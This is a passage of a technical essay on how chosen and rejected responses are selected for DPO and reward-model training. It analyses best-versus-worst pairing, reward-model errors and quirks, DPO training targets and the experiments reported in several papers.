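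In this example, the lowest-scoring answer is also almost always wrong. Many best-versus-worst pairs drawn from 200 samples would therefore contain two wrong answers, one with a high score and one with a low score. Such a pair provides no information about correctness, and the two answers probably differ in a quirk or some minor virtue. Random pairs would at least include many contrasts between right and wrong answers.

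### What real reward models do

Kwa and colleagues measured score distributions for two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 short texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked close to normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. Its results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't show that the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect they aren't. The scores on the Llama texts also had a longer tail at the low end. Best-versus-worst pairing takes its rejected responses from that end, but this literature's discussion of heavy tails is almost entirely about the high end.

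Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that selection by trained reward models closely resembles selection among normally distributed values. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. A formula based on choosing among independent, normally distributed values explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

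Their theory also implies that selection can't raise average quality by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $M$ is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from, and $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to the prompt. The score gap has no such ceiling, so any growth in it beyond that point is error. The ceiling is unlikely to matter for small samples. Even for the best of 200, it becomes the tighter limit only when $pM$ is below about 40.

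The normal model is incomplete, however, because it implies that stronger selection never reduces quality, and Gao and colleagues found that it can. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it. They then used the imitations to pick the best of up to 60,000 responses. As the number of responses grew, quality first rose and then declined.

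They attribute most of the decline to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches responses so unlike the reward model's training data that the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words stop helping. This kind of error appears only near the extremes. It would add to the imbalance predicted in the table above, which assumes a constant correlation.

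Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 13 open reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, high scores were associated with correct answers. In the other six, all in code generation, responses in the top eighth by score were correct less often than the average response. For three of the reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, the top-scored program was less likely to be correct than one picked at random, by up to 17 percentage points. A developer who used one of these models to build best-versus-worst pairs for code would often mark a faulty program as chosen.

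A scorer that is accurate on average can still fail on the responses it scores highest. In one simulation, the scorer ordered 83% of ordinary pairs correctly, but selection eventually did harm.

The tails matter more as $N$ grows. A defect confined to the top 1% of responses has little effect until $N$ approaches 100. The best of five averages the 83rd percentile, and the best of 200 the 99.5th. The recipes in *SimPO* and *LLM-jp-4* take four or five samples per prompt, so the normal model is probably a fair guide for them and the exotic cases above are unlikely. Those cases become a real concern with dozens or hundreds of samples. Even then, selection can't move outside the policy's own range of responses, as reinforcement learning can. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of moderately heavy tails, the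 expected score of the best of $N$ grows no faster than a power of $\log N$.

### The case for extremes

The best argument for best-versus-worst pairing is that it puts the two responses in the right order. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) supports this argument with a theorem and an experiment. A base model labels the pairs, and a student reward model learns from them.

Let $P_\theta(y_1 \succ y_2)$ be the base model's probability that $y_1$ is better than $y_2$, and $P^*(y_1 \succ y_2)$ the true probability. The theorem assumes that the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$, for any prompt and any pair of responses. It concludes that, as $N$ grows, the best-versus-worst pair is in the correct order with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. The proof is short:

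1. With enough samples, the best-versus-worst pair is the one on which the base model is most confident. No other pair has a higher $P_\theta$.
2. The true probability for this pair is at most $\epsilon$ below the base model's, by assumption.
3. Now take a pair whose order is certain in truth, with $P^* = 1$. The base model's probability for it is at least $1 - \epsilon$, again by assumption.
4. By step 1, the best-versus-worst pair has a $P_\theta$ of at least $1-\epsilon$ as well. By step 2, its $P^*$ is at least $1 - 2\epsilon$.

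Random pairing has no such guarantee, because many random pairs are near-ties that the base model orders almost by chance.

Pace and colleagues trained a base model on half of a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model each had 11 billion parameters. For the prompts in the other half, they sampled summaries from the policy and used the base model to select each pair and rank its two summaries. They then trained student models on an equal mix of human and machine-made pairs. The last column shows the percentage of prompts on which the student's top-ranked summary out of 64 beat a single summary from the same policy, according to a separate model trained on human preferences.

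| Training data | Agreement with held-out human comparisons | Win rate of top-ranked summary |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best-versus-worst pairs, N = 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Only best-versus-worst pairs improved both measures. The benefit grew with $N$, as did the pairs' accuracy as judged by GPT-4, which eventually exceeded that of high-confidence human comparisons. Dropping the pairs on which the base model was least confident, which amounts to filtering for large gaps, helped further. The hacking that Pace and colleagues had warned of did not appear for $N$ up to 64.

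This is good evidence that more of the pairs are ordered correctly, as the normal model predicts, but that can't explain the whole table. For a base model that is right on 72.5% of random pairs, the normal model predicts close to 90% accuracy on best-versus-random pairs at $N = 64$, yet the student trained on those pairs agreed with people slightly less than the student trained on random pairs. The differences of about a point may be noise. Which comparisons a dataset contains may also matter. Pukdee and colleagues show that a larger $N$ widens the margins but narrows the range of responses that the pairs compare.

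The experiment provides less evidence about quirks, because it did not count features in the chosen and rejected summaries. Its measures of success all come from human preferences or from models that imitate or approximate them, so a bias that the base model shared with people would have counted as accuracy. The summaries were also limited to 128 tokens, which left little room for padding. A benefit for reward models need not carry over to policies, since Xiao and colleagues found that policies trained with DPO got worse as $N$ grew.

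### When the theorem's premise fails

The theorem assumes a limit on the base model's error that holds for every possible pair, which is a much stronger condition than a low average error. Best-versus-worst selection favors the pairs where the error is high even though the average is low. In the earlier example, where 1% of responses are degenerate but score highest, the scorer's average error on random pairs could be as low as 2%. But its error on pairs of a degenerate and an ordinary response is close to 1, so $1 - 2\epsilon$ is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee.

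A single pair on which the scorer is confidently wrong voids the guarantee, because it puts $\epsilon$ above one half. To guarantee that 90% of pairs are in the right order, $\epsilon$ has to be 0.05 or less everywhere. A base model that disagrees with people on 27.5% of test pairs is unlikely to meet that standard, even if many of its misses are near-ties on which people disagree among themselves. Christian and colleagues found a direct counterexample for one small reward model, an ungrammatical string of cheerful phrases that received a very high score.

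The support for large $N$ is therefore empirical, and extends only to the scorers, tasks and sample sizes that researchers have checked. Best-versus-worst pairs may still usually be in the right order, since the policy may never produce the responses on which the scorer fails. In the experiment with summaries, the order did improve.

### Why a correct label does not make a pair free of quirks

Even where the guarantee holds, it concerns only which response is better. A training pair also contains every other difference between the two responses.

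In the normal model, removing mislabelled pairs only slightly reduces how often the chosen response has more of the quirk. For the quirk in the table, which has a correlation of 0.2, if a perfect judge removes every pair in which the worse response was chosen, the share of random pairs that favour the quirk falls from 56% to 54%. Among best-versus-worst pairs with $N = 5$, it falls from about 63% to about 62%. The judge removes few of these pairs because 92% were already in the right order. The correctly ordered best-versus-worst pairs favour the quirk about as often as misordered random pairs, which favour it 63% of the time.

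With the optimizer's curse, too, picking the best option does not prevent the selection of a favourable error. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their original figures, give results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring options are two standard deviations of estimation error apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 92% of the time, but its estimate is still too high by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

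A quirk can strongly affect which pairs a scorer produces, even when the scorer meets the theorem's premise almost perfectly. Suppose half the responses are right and half wrong, and half of each group have headings. The scorer separates right from wrong by a wide margin, and its only error is to add a hundredth of a point for headings. In a Bradley-Terry model, this error changes the probability for any pair by at most a quarter of a percentage point. The theorem therefore guarantees the correct order at least 99.5% of the time.

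The hundredth of a point still decides every tie. In random pairs, the imbalance in headings is 25%, because in a quarter of the pairs the two responses are equally good but only one has headings. With the best and worst of five, it is 59%. With 64 samples, it is practically 100%, because the chosen response is almost always right and has headings, while the rejected one is wrong and has none. Every label is correct, but the data provide no way to distinguish being right from having headings.

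This kind of amplification arises when a sample contains several responses of about equal quality at the top or the bottom, even without heavy tails or confident mistakes. It should become more common as policies improve and more of their responses to a prompt are right. Looking for mislabelled pairs would not reveal it, so a developer would have to compare the features of the chosen and rejected responses, or include pairs in which a right answer without headings beats a wrong answer with them. In this example, random pairing produces such pairs for one prompt in eight, while best-versus-worst pairing with 64 samples produces almost none.

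## What DPO learns from extreme pairs

DPO doesn't use the reward model's scores, so what the policy learns from a set of pairs depends on how often each kind of response appears as chosen and as rejected. Those frequencies define a training target, which has a simple formula for the two common pairing rules.

### The target for separate samples

The derivation is easiest if the chosen and rejected responses come from two separate samples. Let $p_c(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ turns up as the chosen response, and $p_r(y)$ the probability that it turns up as the rejected one. Two responses $a$ and $b$ then meet with $a$ as the chosen one at a rate of $p_c(a)\,p_r(b)$, and with $b$ as the chosen one at a rate of $p_c(b)\,p_r(a)$. The share of their meetings in which $a$ is the chosen response is

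$$\frac{p_c(a)\,p_r(b)}{p_c(a)\,p_r(b)+p_c(b)\,p_r(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_c(a)}{p_r(a)} - \log\frac{p_c(b)}{p_r(b)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(p_c/p_r)$ in place of the score. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this log ratio, plus any constant that depends only on the prompt, minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, and they derive it for pairs built from $N$ samples.

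Let $F(y)$ be the share of the policy's responses to the prompt that score below $y$. (Without ties, this is the $U$ in the earlier formula for imbalance.) If every single response is rare, selecting the best of $N$ multiplies the probability of $y$ by $N F^{N-1}$, and selecting the worst multiplies it by $N(1-F)^{N-1}$. Under best-versus-random pairing the rejected response is roughly an ordinary draw from the policy. The targets are therefore

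$$r_{\text{worst}}(y) = (N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}, \qquad r_{\text{random}}(y) = (N-1)\log F,$$

up to a constant. For $N = 5$ they take these values:

| $F$ | Best-versus-worst | Best-versus-random | Best-versus-random, counted from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −11.8 | −12.0 | −9.2 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 11.8 | −0.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 18.4 | −0.04 | 2.7 |

Adding a constant to a whole column changes nothing, so the last column is the fairer comparison with best-versus-worst pairing. The two rules treat low-scoring responses similarly but differ on high-scoring ones. Best-versus-worst pairing puts a response at the 99th percentile 6.6 points above one at the 95th, which corresponds to a preference of 99.9% in the Bradley-Terry formula. Best-versus-random pairing puts it 0.16 points above, which corresponds to 54%. A policy trained on best-versus-random pairs therefore learns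 mainly what to avoid. It should learn much less of a quirk that mostly reorders responses that are already good, as a bias toward headings might.

DPO has $\beta h_\theta$ where the Bradley-Terry loss has a score. If the reference model wrote the responses, the policies that match the two targets are

$$\pi_{\text{worst}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{F}{1-F}\right)^{(N-1)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_{\text{random}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,F^{(N-1)/\beta}.$$

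The second policy behaves as if it drew $1+(N-1)/\beta$ responses and returned the highest-scoring one. For $N=5$, that is the best of 5 responses at $\beta=1$ and the best of 41 at $\beta=0.1$, a common setting. The first policy is more extreme. Once $(N-1)/\beta$ exceeds 1, its factor rises so steeply near $F=1$ that the highest-scoring response would get nearly all the probability, even if that response is a rare degenerate string.

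A larger $N$ or a smaller $\beta$ strengthens the tilt towards high scores. Only the ratio $(N-1)/\beta$ appears in the formulas, so doubling $\beta$ would exactly offset an increase from five samples to nine.

### Only the scorer's ranking counts

Both targets depend only on the order of the scores, so the size of a scoring error matters only through the number of other responses it moves a response past.

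Suppose the scorer from the earlier example, which adds a hundredth of a point for headings, puts right answers 10 points above wrong ones. With $N=5$, the best-versus-worst target puts right answers 8.6 points above wrong ones with the same formatting, and right answers with headings 4.7 points above right answers without them. The preference for headings is a thousand times smaller than the preference for right answers in the scores, but more than half as large in the target. The policy would learn the scorer's mistakes firmly along with its correct judgments, even mistakes that barely affected the scores.

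More samples don't change this proportion much. The value of headings among right answers is between 0.54 and 0.59 times the value of being right, whether $N$ is 2, 5 or 64. Similarly, in the normal model, the error's share of the score gap stayed constant as the gap grew.

Errors that vary between scoring calls have a weaker effect than a quirk, which is the same on every call and so enters the target at full strength. Suppose a language model grader puts a response at the 95th percentile half the time and at the 50th otherwise. For $N=5$, the response's best-versus-worst target is 2.6, well below 5.9, the average of the two values in the table, because the response is sometimes the rejected one.

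### Why real pairs have no finite optimum

In practice, both responses come from the same $N$ samples and are ranked by their scores, so whenever $a$ and $b$ are paired, the same one is preferred. No pair in the data has the opposite preference, so the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between them. Pukdee and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible model can reduce the loss indefinitely this way.

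Some pairs are reversed when the responses come from separate samples, and these reversals keep the targets finite. With $N=5$, the worst response of one sample outscores the best of another in 1 of 252 cases, and an ordinary draw outscores the best of five in 1 of 6.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that best-versus-random and best-versus-worst pairing lead to the same loss and differ only in how often each comparison occurs. Their result includes $N=2$, which is random pairing. With unlimited training and a model that can represent anything, all three rules would therefore teach the model the scorer's complete ranking, including its quirks, so using random pairs would not protect against them.

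The selection rules give different results in practice because training stops long before the policy converges. Developers usually make only a few passes over the pairs. A pair's weight in the gradient falls below 2% once $\beta$ times its implicit reward gap reaches 4, whereas the best-versus-worst target for five samples puts the 95th percentile 23.6 points above the 5th. A larger $\beta$ makes the weight shrink sooner but doesn't give the loss a minimum. All responses also share the same network parameters, so the policy can't set each response's probability independently.

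The early steps therefore matter a lot. At the first step every pair has the same weight, so the update follows the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If a policy could adjust correctness and headings separately and with equal ease, the first step would change each in proportion to its imbalance in the data. The imbalances in the headings example are as follows.

| Rule | Imbalance in correctness | Imbalance in headings | Headings relative to correctness |
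|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Best-versus-random, N = 5 | 59% | 37% | 0.63 |
| Best-versus-worst, N = 5 | 94% | 59% | 0.63 |
| Best-versus-worst, N = 64 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Selecting extremes does shift the balance towards the quirk here. The imbalance in correctness can't exceed 100%, so the imbalance in headings catches up as $N$ grows. A short training run on extreme pairs would give headings more weight relative to correctness than a short run on random pairs, although the separate-sample targets predict almost no change.

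It is unclear how well those targets describe real pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the reward functions stay within fixed bounds, the best fit to real pairs approaches the best fit to separate samples as $N$ grows. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/(N-1)$ for best-versus-random pairing and to $\rho^N$ for best-versus-worst, with $\rho$ below 1. In the proof, however, $\rho$ depends on the probabilities of the single best and single worst response. Any particular long text is so improbable that $\rho$ is practically 1, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for five or even 200 samples. At $N=2$ the targets describe real pairs poorly, since both rules pick the same pair but have different target formulas. The targets are more plausible for large samples, because the highest and lowest of many draws are nearly independent.

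### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

A larger $N$ has two opposite effects on how easily a model learns from the pairs. The first is to widen the margin, which is the difference between two responses in the target. Pukdee and colleagues show that margins grow roughly in proportion to $N$, so a model can make larger errors in its estimates and still get the order right. The margin grows faster when the policy produces many responses that rank between the two.

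The second effect concerns connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover those that matter later. For two reward functions $f$ and $g$, let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the gaps that they assign to a pair. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

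over all the functions that the model could learn. When it is low, two quite different reward functions can be nearly indistinguishable on the training pairs. The headings example is an extreme case. Let $f$ give one point for being right and $g$ one point for having headings. They assign different gaps to five in eight random pairs, but to practically none of the best-versus-worst pairs from 64 samples.

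As $N$ grows, best-versus-random pairs increasingly compare one top response with everything else, and best-versus-worst pairs approach a single comparison between the top and the bottom. The proof that coverage falls is incomplete for best-versus-worst pairing because the lower bound on connectivity shrinks with $N$ but the upper bound does not. The evidence for a decline in that case comes from measurements by Pukdee and colleagues.

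The first test of the trade-off used synthetic data with 16 possible responses and a known reward. With few pairs, larger $N$ gave more accurate reward models. From 8,192 pairs upwards, $N=2$ matched or beat the larger values, and with 131,072 pairs its lead over $N=8$ reached 10%. The second test used prompts from UltraFeedback and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ranked by an existing reward model. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, although the smaller dataset required generating twice as many responses. With more pairs, small $N$ matched large $N$ but, unlike in the synthetic test, never beat it. Best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random pairs when data was scarce, and the two performed similarly when it was plentiful.

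They recommend using a large $N$ when labels are scarce, and a small $N$ when labels are easy to get, with the saved computation spent on more pairs. A reward model can label many responses with little computation, so their advice favours a small $N$ for the pipelines considered here.

The pool of responses sampled from also matters. In an experiment with 512 pairs and $N=4$, Pukdee and colleagues varied how often responses from different parts of the score range appeared. For safety comparisons, adding low-scoring responses helped, but adding high-scoring ones hurt substantially. They attribute this to the number of mediocre responses between harmful and acceptable ones.

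Wide gaps may also help DPO train faster. In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on the smallest gradient that DPO reaches in a given number of steps. A small gradient means that training has nearly settled. They conclude that the bound falls if the data contain more pairs with both a large score gap and a large implicit reward gap. The result assumes that sampling is otherwise uniform over all responses, that the policy is a softmax (it turns one number per response into probabilities), and that gradients are bounded.

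The second requirement is restrictive. At the first training step every implicit reward gap is zero, so no pair qualifies, however far apart its scores are. Later, the only pairs that qualify are those the policy already separates widely, where little remains to learn. The theorem as printed also mistakenly weights these pairs by a factor $\mu$ between 0 and 1 relative to uniform sampling, which would make them rarer and the bound looser. The argument works for $\mu$ above 1. Even then, it only gives a reason to expect the policy to fit the scorer's order faster, whether or not that order is right.

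### From a perfect judge to a flawed one

Pukdee and colleagues assume that the best and worst responses are chosen by the true reward. Under that assumption, the targets preserve the true ranking, and a wide margin protects it from estimation errors. If a scorer whose numbers combine quality and error chooses the responses instead, the same mathematics holds with the scorer's ranking in place of the true one. A fitted reward that is perfectly accurate by the theorem's standard would then agree perfectly with the scorer.

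A wide margin protects a false preference from estimation errors just as well as it protects a true one. Suppose two equally good responses sit at the 60th and 90th percentiles only because the second has headings. With $N=5$, the best-versus-worst target separates them by 7.2 points, exactly as it would if the second were much better.

Leaving out comparisons between middling responses also does more harm when the scorer is flawed. These pairs would only refine a correct ranking if the scorer were perfect, but when it favors headings, some of them would counter that bias, such as pairs in which a plain right answer beats a wrong one with headings. A flexible model can still recover the scorer's order from the remaining pairs, but a model with limited data may learn to prefer headings because that is a simpler way to explain them.

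The experiments don't test any of this, because the same reward model supplied the labels for training and testing on UltraFeedback. A student that copied one of its quirks would have scored higher. The test on school mathematics has checkable answers, so it could have exposed the reward model's mistakes, but Pukdee and colleagues kept only test pairs in which the reward model scored the correct answer at least 2 points higher. This filter removed the many pairs in which it had scored the incorrect answer higher. The finding that larger $N$ helps when pairs are scarce is therefore evidence that a larger $N$ lets a student learn the reward model's ranking, including its mistakes, from fewer pairs.

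### Training towards a known target

Choosing the target in advance is one remedy for the missing optimum. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) train on the best and worst of $n$ samples, but aim for a policy whose responses resemble the best of $n$. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) pursue the same aim with a different algorithm.

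A best-of-$n$ policy beats the reference model in a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons, as ranked by the scorer. Its KL divergence from the reference model, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved, is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For $n=8$, the win rate is 89% and the divergence is 1.2. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch show that no policy with the same divergence can improve on the win rate by as much as one percentage point.

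For the best-of-$n$ policy, the log-ratio $h$ is $(n-1)\log F$ plus a constant, the same function as the best-versus-random target. Averaged over best-versus-worst pairs, its implicit reward gap is

$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k},$$

which is 8.3 for five samples and 18.2 for eight. The BoNBoN loss penalises the squared difference between the policy's gap and this number, so a gap that is too wide costs as much as one that is too narrow. It also includes a term for ordinary training on the best response, because the squared loss alone can fall while both responses become less likely.

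Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch tested BoNBoN with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and summarisation, using eight samples per prompt. They compared it with DPO and with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. They trained both baselines on the original pairs and on the best-and-worst pairs, with several values of $\beta$. To match BoNBoN's win rate, the baselines had to move much further from the reference model's behaviour, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. Estimates of KL divergence largely failed to reflect this change.

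Best-of-8 sampling with the same scorer barely changed the length, so much of the extra length probably came from the training loss rather than the scorer's bias toward long answers. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch report that the squared loss without the extra term tends to shift probability to very long responses when it lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. So if a policy writes longer responses after training on best-versus-worst pairs, that alone doesn't prove that the pairs amplified a length bias.

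A known target limits how hard training pushes the model, but training still follows the reward model's ranking. The same reward model ranked the samples and judged the results in these experiments, so they can't show whether BoNBoN reduces the effect of the reward model's biases.

### Pairs that are too alike

The loophole that BoNBoN closes exists in DPO as well. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, note that one can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by the same factor, and spread the remaining probability over other responses in any way, without changing the loss. The probabilities of responses outside the data therefore depend on how the network generalises. With large samples, most middling responses are outside the data because best-versus-worst pairing rarely selects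 them.

A single training step shows when the chosen response loses probability. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with respect to the network's parameters. A small step on this pair changes the log-probability of the chosen response by an amount proportional to

$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l.$$

If the responses have little in common, the second term is small and the chosen response's log-probability rises. If they are nearly identical, the two terms almost cancel, and the chosen response's log-probability falls whenever the second term is larger. The rejected response's log-probability then falls even more, so the loss still decreases.

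*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the effect likelihood displacement and shows that it can move probability from the chosen response to responses with the opposite meaning. In one case, training a model to refuse unsafe prompts made it less safe. The paper traces such failures to pairs whose two responses are too similar, and measures that similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which it derives from the model's internal representations. Removing pairs with high scores prevented the loss of safety.

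Similarity between pairs also matters. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. Unrelated responses hardly changed, but one similar in meaning to the chosen response also became noticeably more likely. After a step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses had become less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to correlations in meaning between responses, which a rule for pairing responses to one prompt can't remove.

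Pairs that differ only in a single flaw give the policy little chance to learn an irrelevant feature, such as the headings in the earlier example, but they are the most prone to displacement. Best-versus-worst pairs probably differ more in their text than random pairs, which would make displacement less likely. The score gap is an imperfect guide to how much the text differs, though, because two solutions that differ in one digit can have very different scores, while two unrelated answers can have the same score.

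## Where in the score distribution the two responses should come from

The theory does not specify how far out in the score distribution each response should be. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training policies on pairs taken from different positions in the same samples.

The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: the chat models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and the base models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which were first fine-tuned on conversations. Each model generated up to 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, except Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which generated up to 400. ArmoRM scored the responses, and each model was then trained with DPO for one pass over the pairs. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed baseline. Its length-controlled win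 rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins after a statistical correction for response length.

### More samples help at first

These are the results of best-versus-worst pairing for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last two columns are calculated rather than measured, assuming that scores are normally distributed.

| Samples per prompt | Length-controlled win rate | Average score gap (standard deviations) | Prompts whose lowest score is over 2 standard deviations below the mean |
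|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.86% | 1.1 | 4% |
| 5 | 45.23% | 2.3 | 11% |
| 20 | 46.88% | 3.7 | 37% |
| 60 | 42.98% | 4.6 | 75% |
| 200 | 43.11% | 5.5 | 99% |
| 400 | 42.01% | 5.9 | over 99.9% |

Before DPO the model won 23.75%. (The paper's table for 400 samples gives 16.58% instead, apparently copied from the results of a different model.)

Taking the best and worst of two samples is the same as random pairing, so the first two rows compare random pairing with the best and worst of five. The best and worst of five won by 13 points. They also won for the other three models, by 9 points for the Mistral chat model, 6 for the base Llama and 1 for the base Mistral. The judge may share some of ArmoRM's biases, but training on these mild extremes clearly did not ruin the policies.

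The decline after 20 samples is less certain. With 805 questions, sampling error alone can reach 1.8 points for each win rate. Meng and colleagues reported 48.2% for the same model with five samples, 3 points above what Xiao and colleagues got from the same recipe. That difference is as large as the drop from 5 samples to 400. The other models give some support for a decline. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining, and the two base models showed no consistent gain from larger samples. Huang and Goyal, who used their own rule for selecting pairs, found that going from five samples to eight raised the win rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat only from 22.4% to 23.4%. They suspect that a single model's responses are not diverse enough for further sampling to help much.

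### The lowest-scoring responses do the damage

Xiao and colleagues then used 200 samples to build all 21 pairings of their seven score positions, and trained one policy per pairing on each model, 84 in total. In most cases, the best result came from choosing the response two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting the one two standard deviations below it. They repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate, followed by the expected score gap if scores are normally distributed.

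| Rejected response | Highest score chosen | Mean plus 2 SD chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% (5.9 SD) | 39.35% (5.0 SD) |
| Mean minus 2 SD | 49.09% (5.0 SD) | 50.71% (4.0 SD) |
| Mean minus 1 SD | 48.27% (4.0 SD) | 48.41% (3.0 SD) |
| Mean | 48.21% (3.0 SD) | 46.79% (2.0 SD) |
| Mean plus 1 SD | 42.32% (2.0 SD) | 35.15% (1.0 SD) |
| Mean plus 2 SD | 28.42% (1.0 SD) | – |

The harm comes from using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. Replacing it with the response two standard deviations below the mean adds 7 points in the first column and 11 in the second. Replacing the highest-scoring response as the chosen one changes little as long as the rejected response is at the mean or below, and it makes the result slightly worse when the rejected response is the lowest-scoring one.

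The size of the gap can't account for this. Two of the pairings have an expected gap of 5.0 standard deviations, one with an extreme chosen response and the other with an extreme rejected response, and their win rates are 49.09% and 39.35%. (If ArmoRM's scores have a longer tail at the low end, the second gap is somewhat wider.)

When Xiao and colleagues used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, win rates stayed within a point of each other whether the rejected response scored at the mean or one or two standard deviations below it. They nevertheless call rejecting at two standard deviations below the mean crucial. Their results suggest mainly that the rejected response should come from outside the top of the distribution and the lowest few percent. Best-versus-random pairing would usually meet that condition, but they did not test it in this experiment.

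The result also does not support moderate gaps in general. The winning pair has a gap of 4 standard deviations, which is moderate only compared with the gap between the best and worst of 400 samples. Best-versus-worst pairing gives a gap of 2.3 standard deviations with five samples and needs about 27 samples to reach 4.

In a further test with 200 samples, they kept the highest-scoring response as chosen and varied which one they rejected. The win rate was 43.11% when they rejected the lowest-scoring response, 43.61% for the one nearest to four standard deviations below the mean, 44.10% for the one nearest to three and 48.12% for the one nearest to two. They conclude that positions beyond two standard deviations don't differ much from the minimum. With normal scores this is almost guaranteed, because the response nearest to four standard deviations below the mean is the lowest-scoring one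 for over 99% of prompts, and the one nearest to three is the lowest for at least three quarters. The first three win rates therefore come from nearly the same data, and their one-point spread roughly indicates how much results vary between training runs. The 4-point rise at two standard deviations is well above that, so it is probably real. It suggests that the trouble comes from responses more than two standard deviations below the mean, which make up only about 2% of normally distributed scores.

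### The best of N against the worst of five

Xiao and colleagues turned this into a simple rule that takes the highest-scoring of all $N$ responses as chosen and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as rejected. They describe the worst of five as a good stand-in for the response at two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but judging by the table, the difference hardly matters.

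With this rule, all four models improved as $N$ grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The policies also kept their performance on four academic benchmarks. With a Skywork reward model in place of ArmoRM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved and then levelled off, which shows that the new rule works with a second reward model. The Skywork check did not include best-versus-worst pairing with large samples, so it doesn't show whether that pairing fails with Skywork too.

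The gain over earlier work is small. Choosing the best of 400 responses and rejecting one that scored two standard deviations below the mean gave 49.1%, compared with the 48.2% Meng and colleagues reported with five responses. SimPO, their variant of DPO, reached 53.7% with the best and worst of five.

### Rejected responses in other experiments

When the pool is small, using the worst response as the rejected one does no harm. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) took five responses of graded quality to each prompt from several models, ranked by a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, always using the best response as the chosen one and varying the rejected one. On UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled win rate, averaged over three runs, was 36.5% with the worst response rejected, and 34.5%, 34.2%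 and 33.6% with successively better ones. Rejecting the worst response also worked slightly better on a second set of prompts.

The chosen response mattered far more than the rejected one. With the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen one in steps raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. This is consistent with the advice to take the best of a large sample and the worst of a small one. That advice doesn't contradict the decline that Xiao and colleagues saw, because the worst of a small sample is seldom in the bottom 2%.

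In an older experiment, policies did best on two sets of school mathematics problems when the rejected solutions in their training pairs had middling scores. Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, had ChatGPT grade ten solutions to each problem from −100 to 100, giving it a correct solution for reference. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO on correct solutions paired with incorrect ones from four groups, whose mean grades were 7.4, 56.3, 75.4 and 86.4. Their explanation for this result is that a very bad solution differs too much from the correct one to teach anything useful, while a nearly correct one differs too little for DPO to pick up.

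The groups overlapped heavily, because the lowest group had a standard deviation of 67.7. Most of the solutions also continued from an intermediate step of a correct solution, so a high grade may only mean that the mistake came late.

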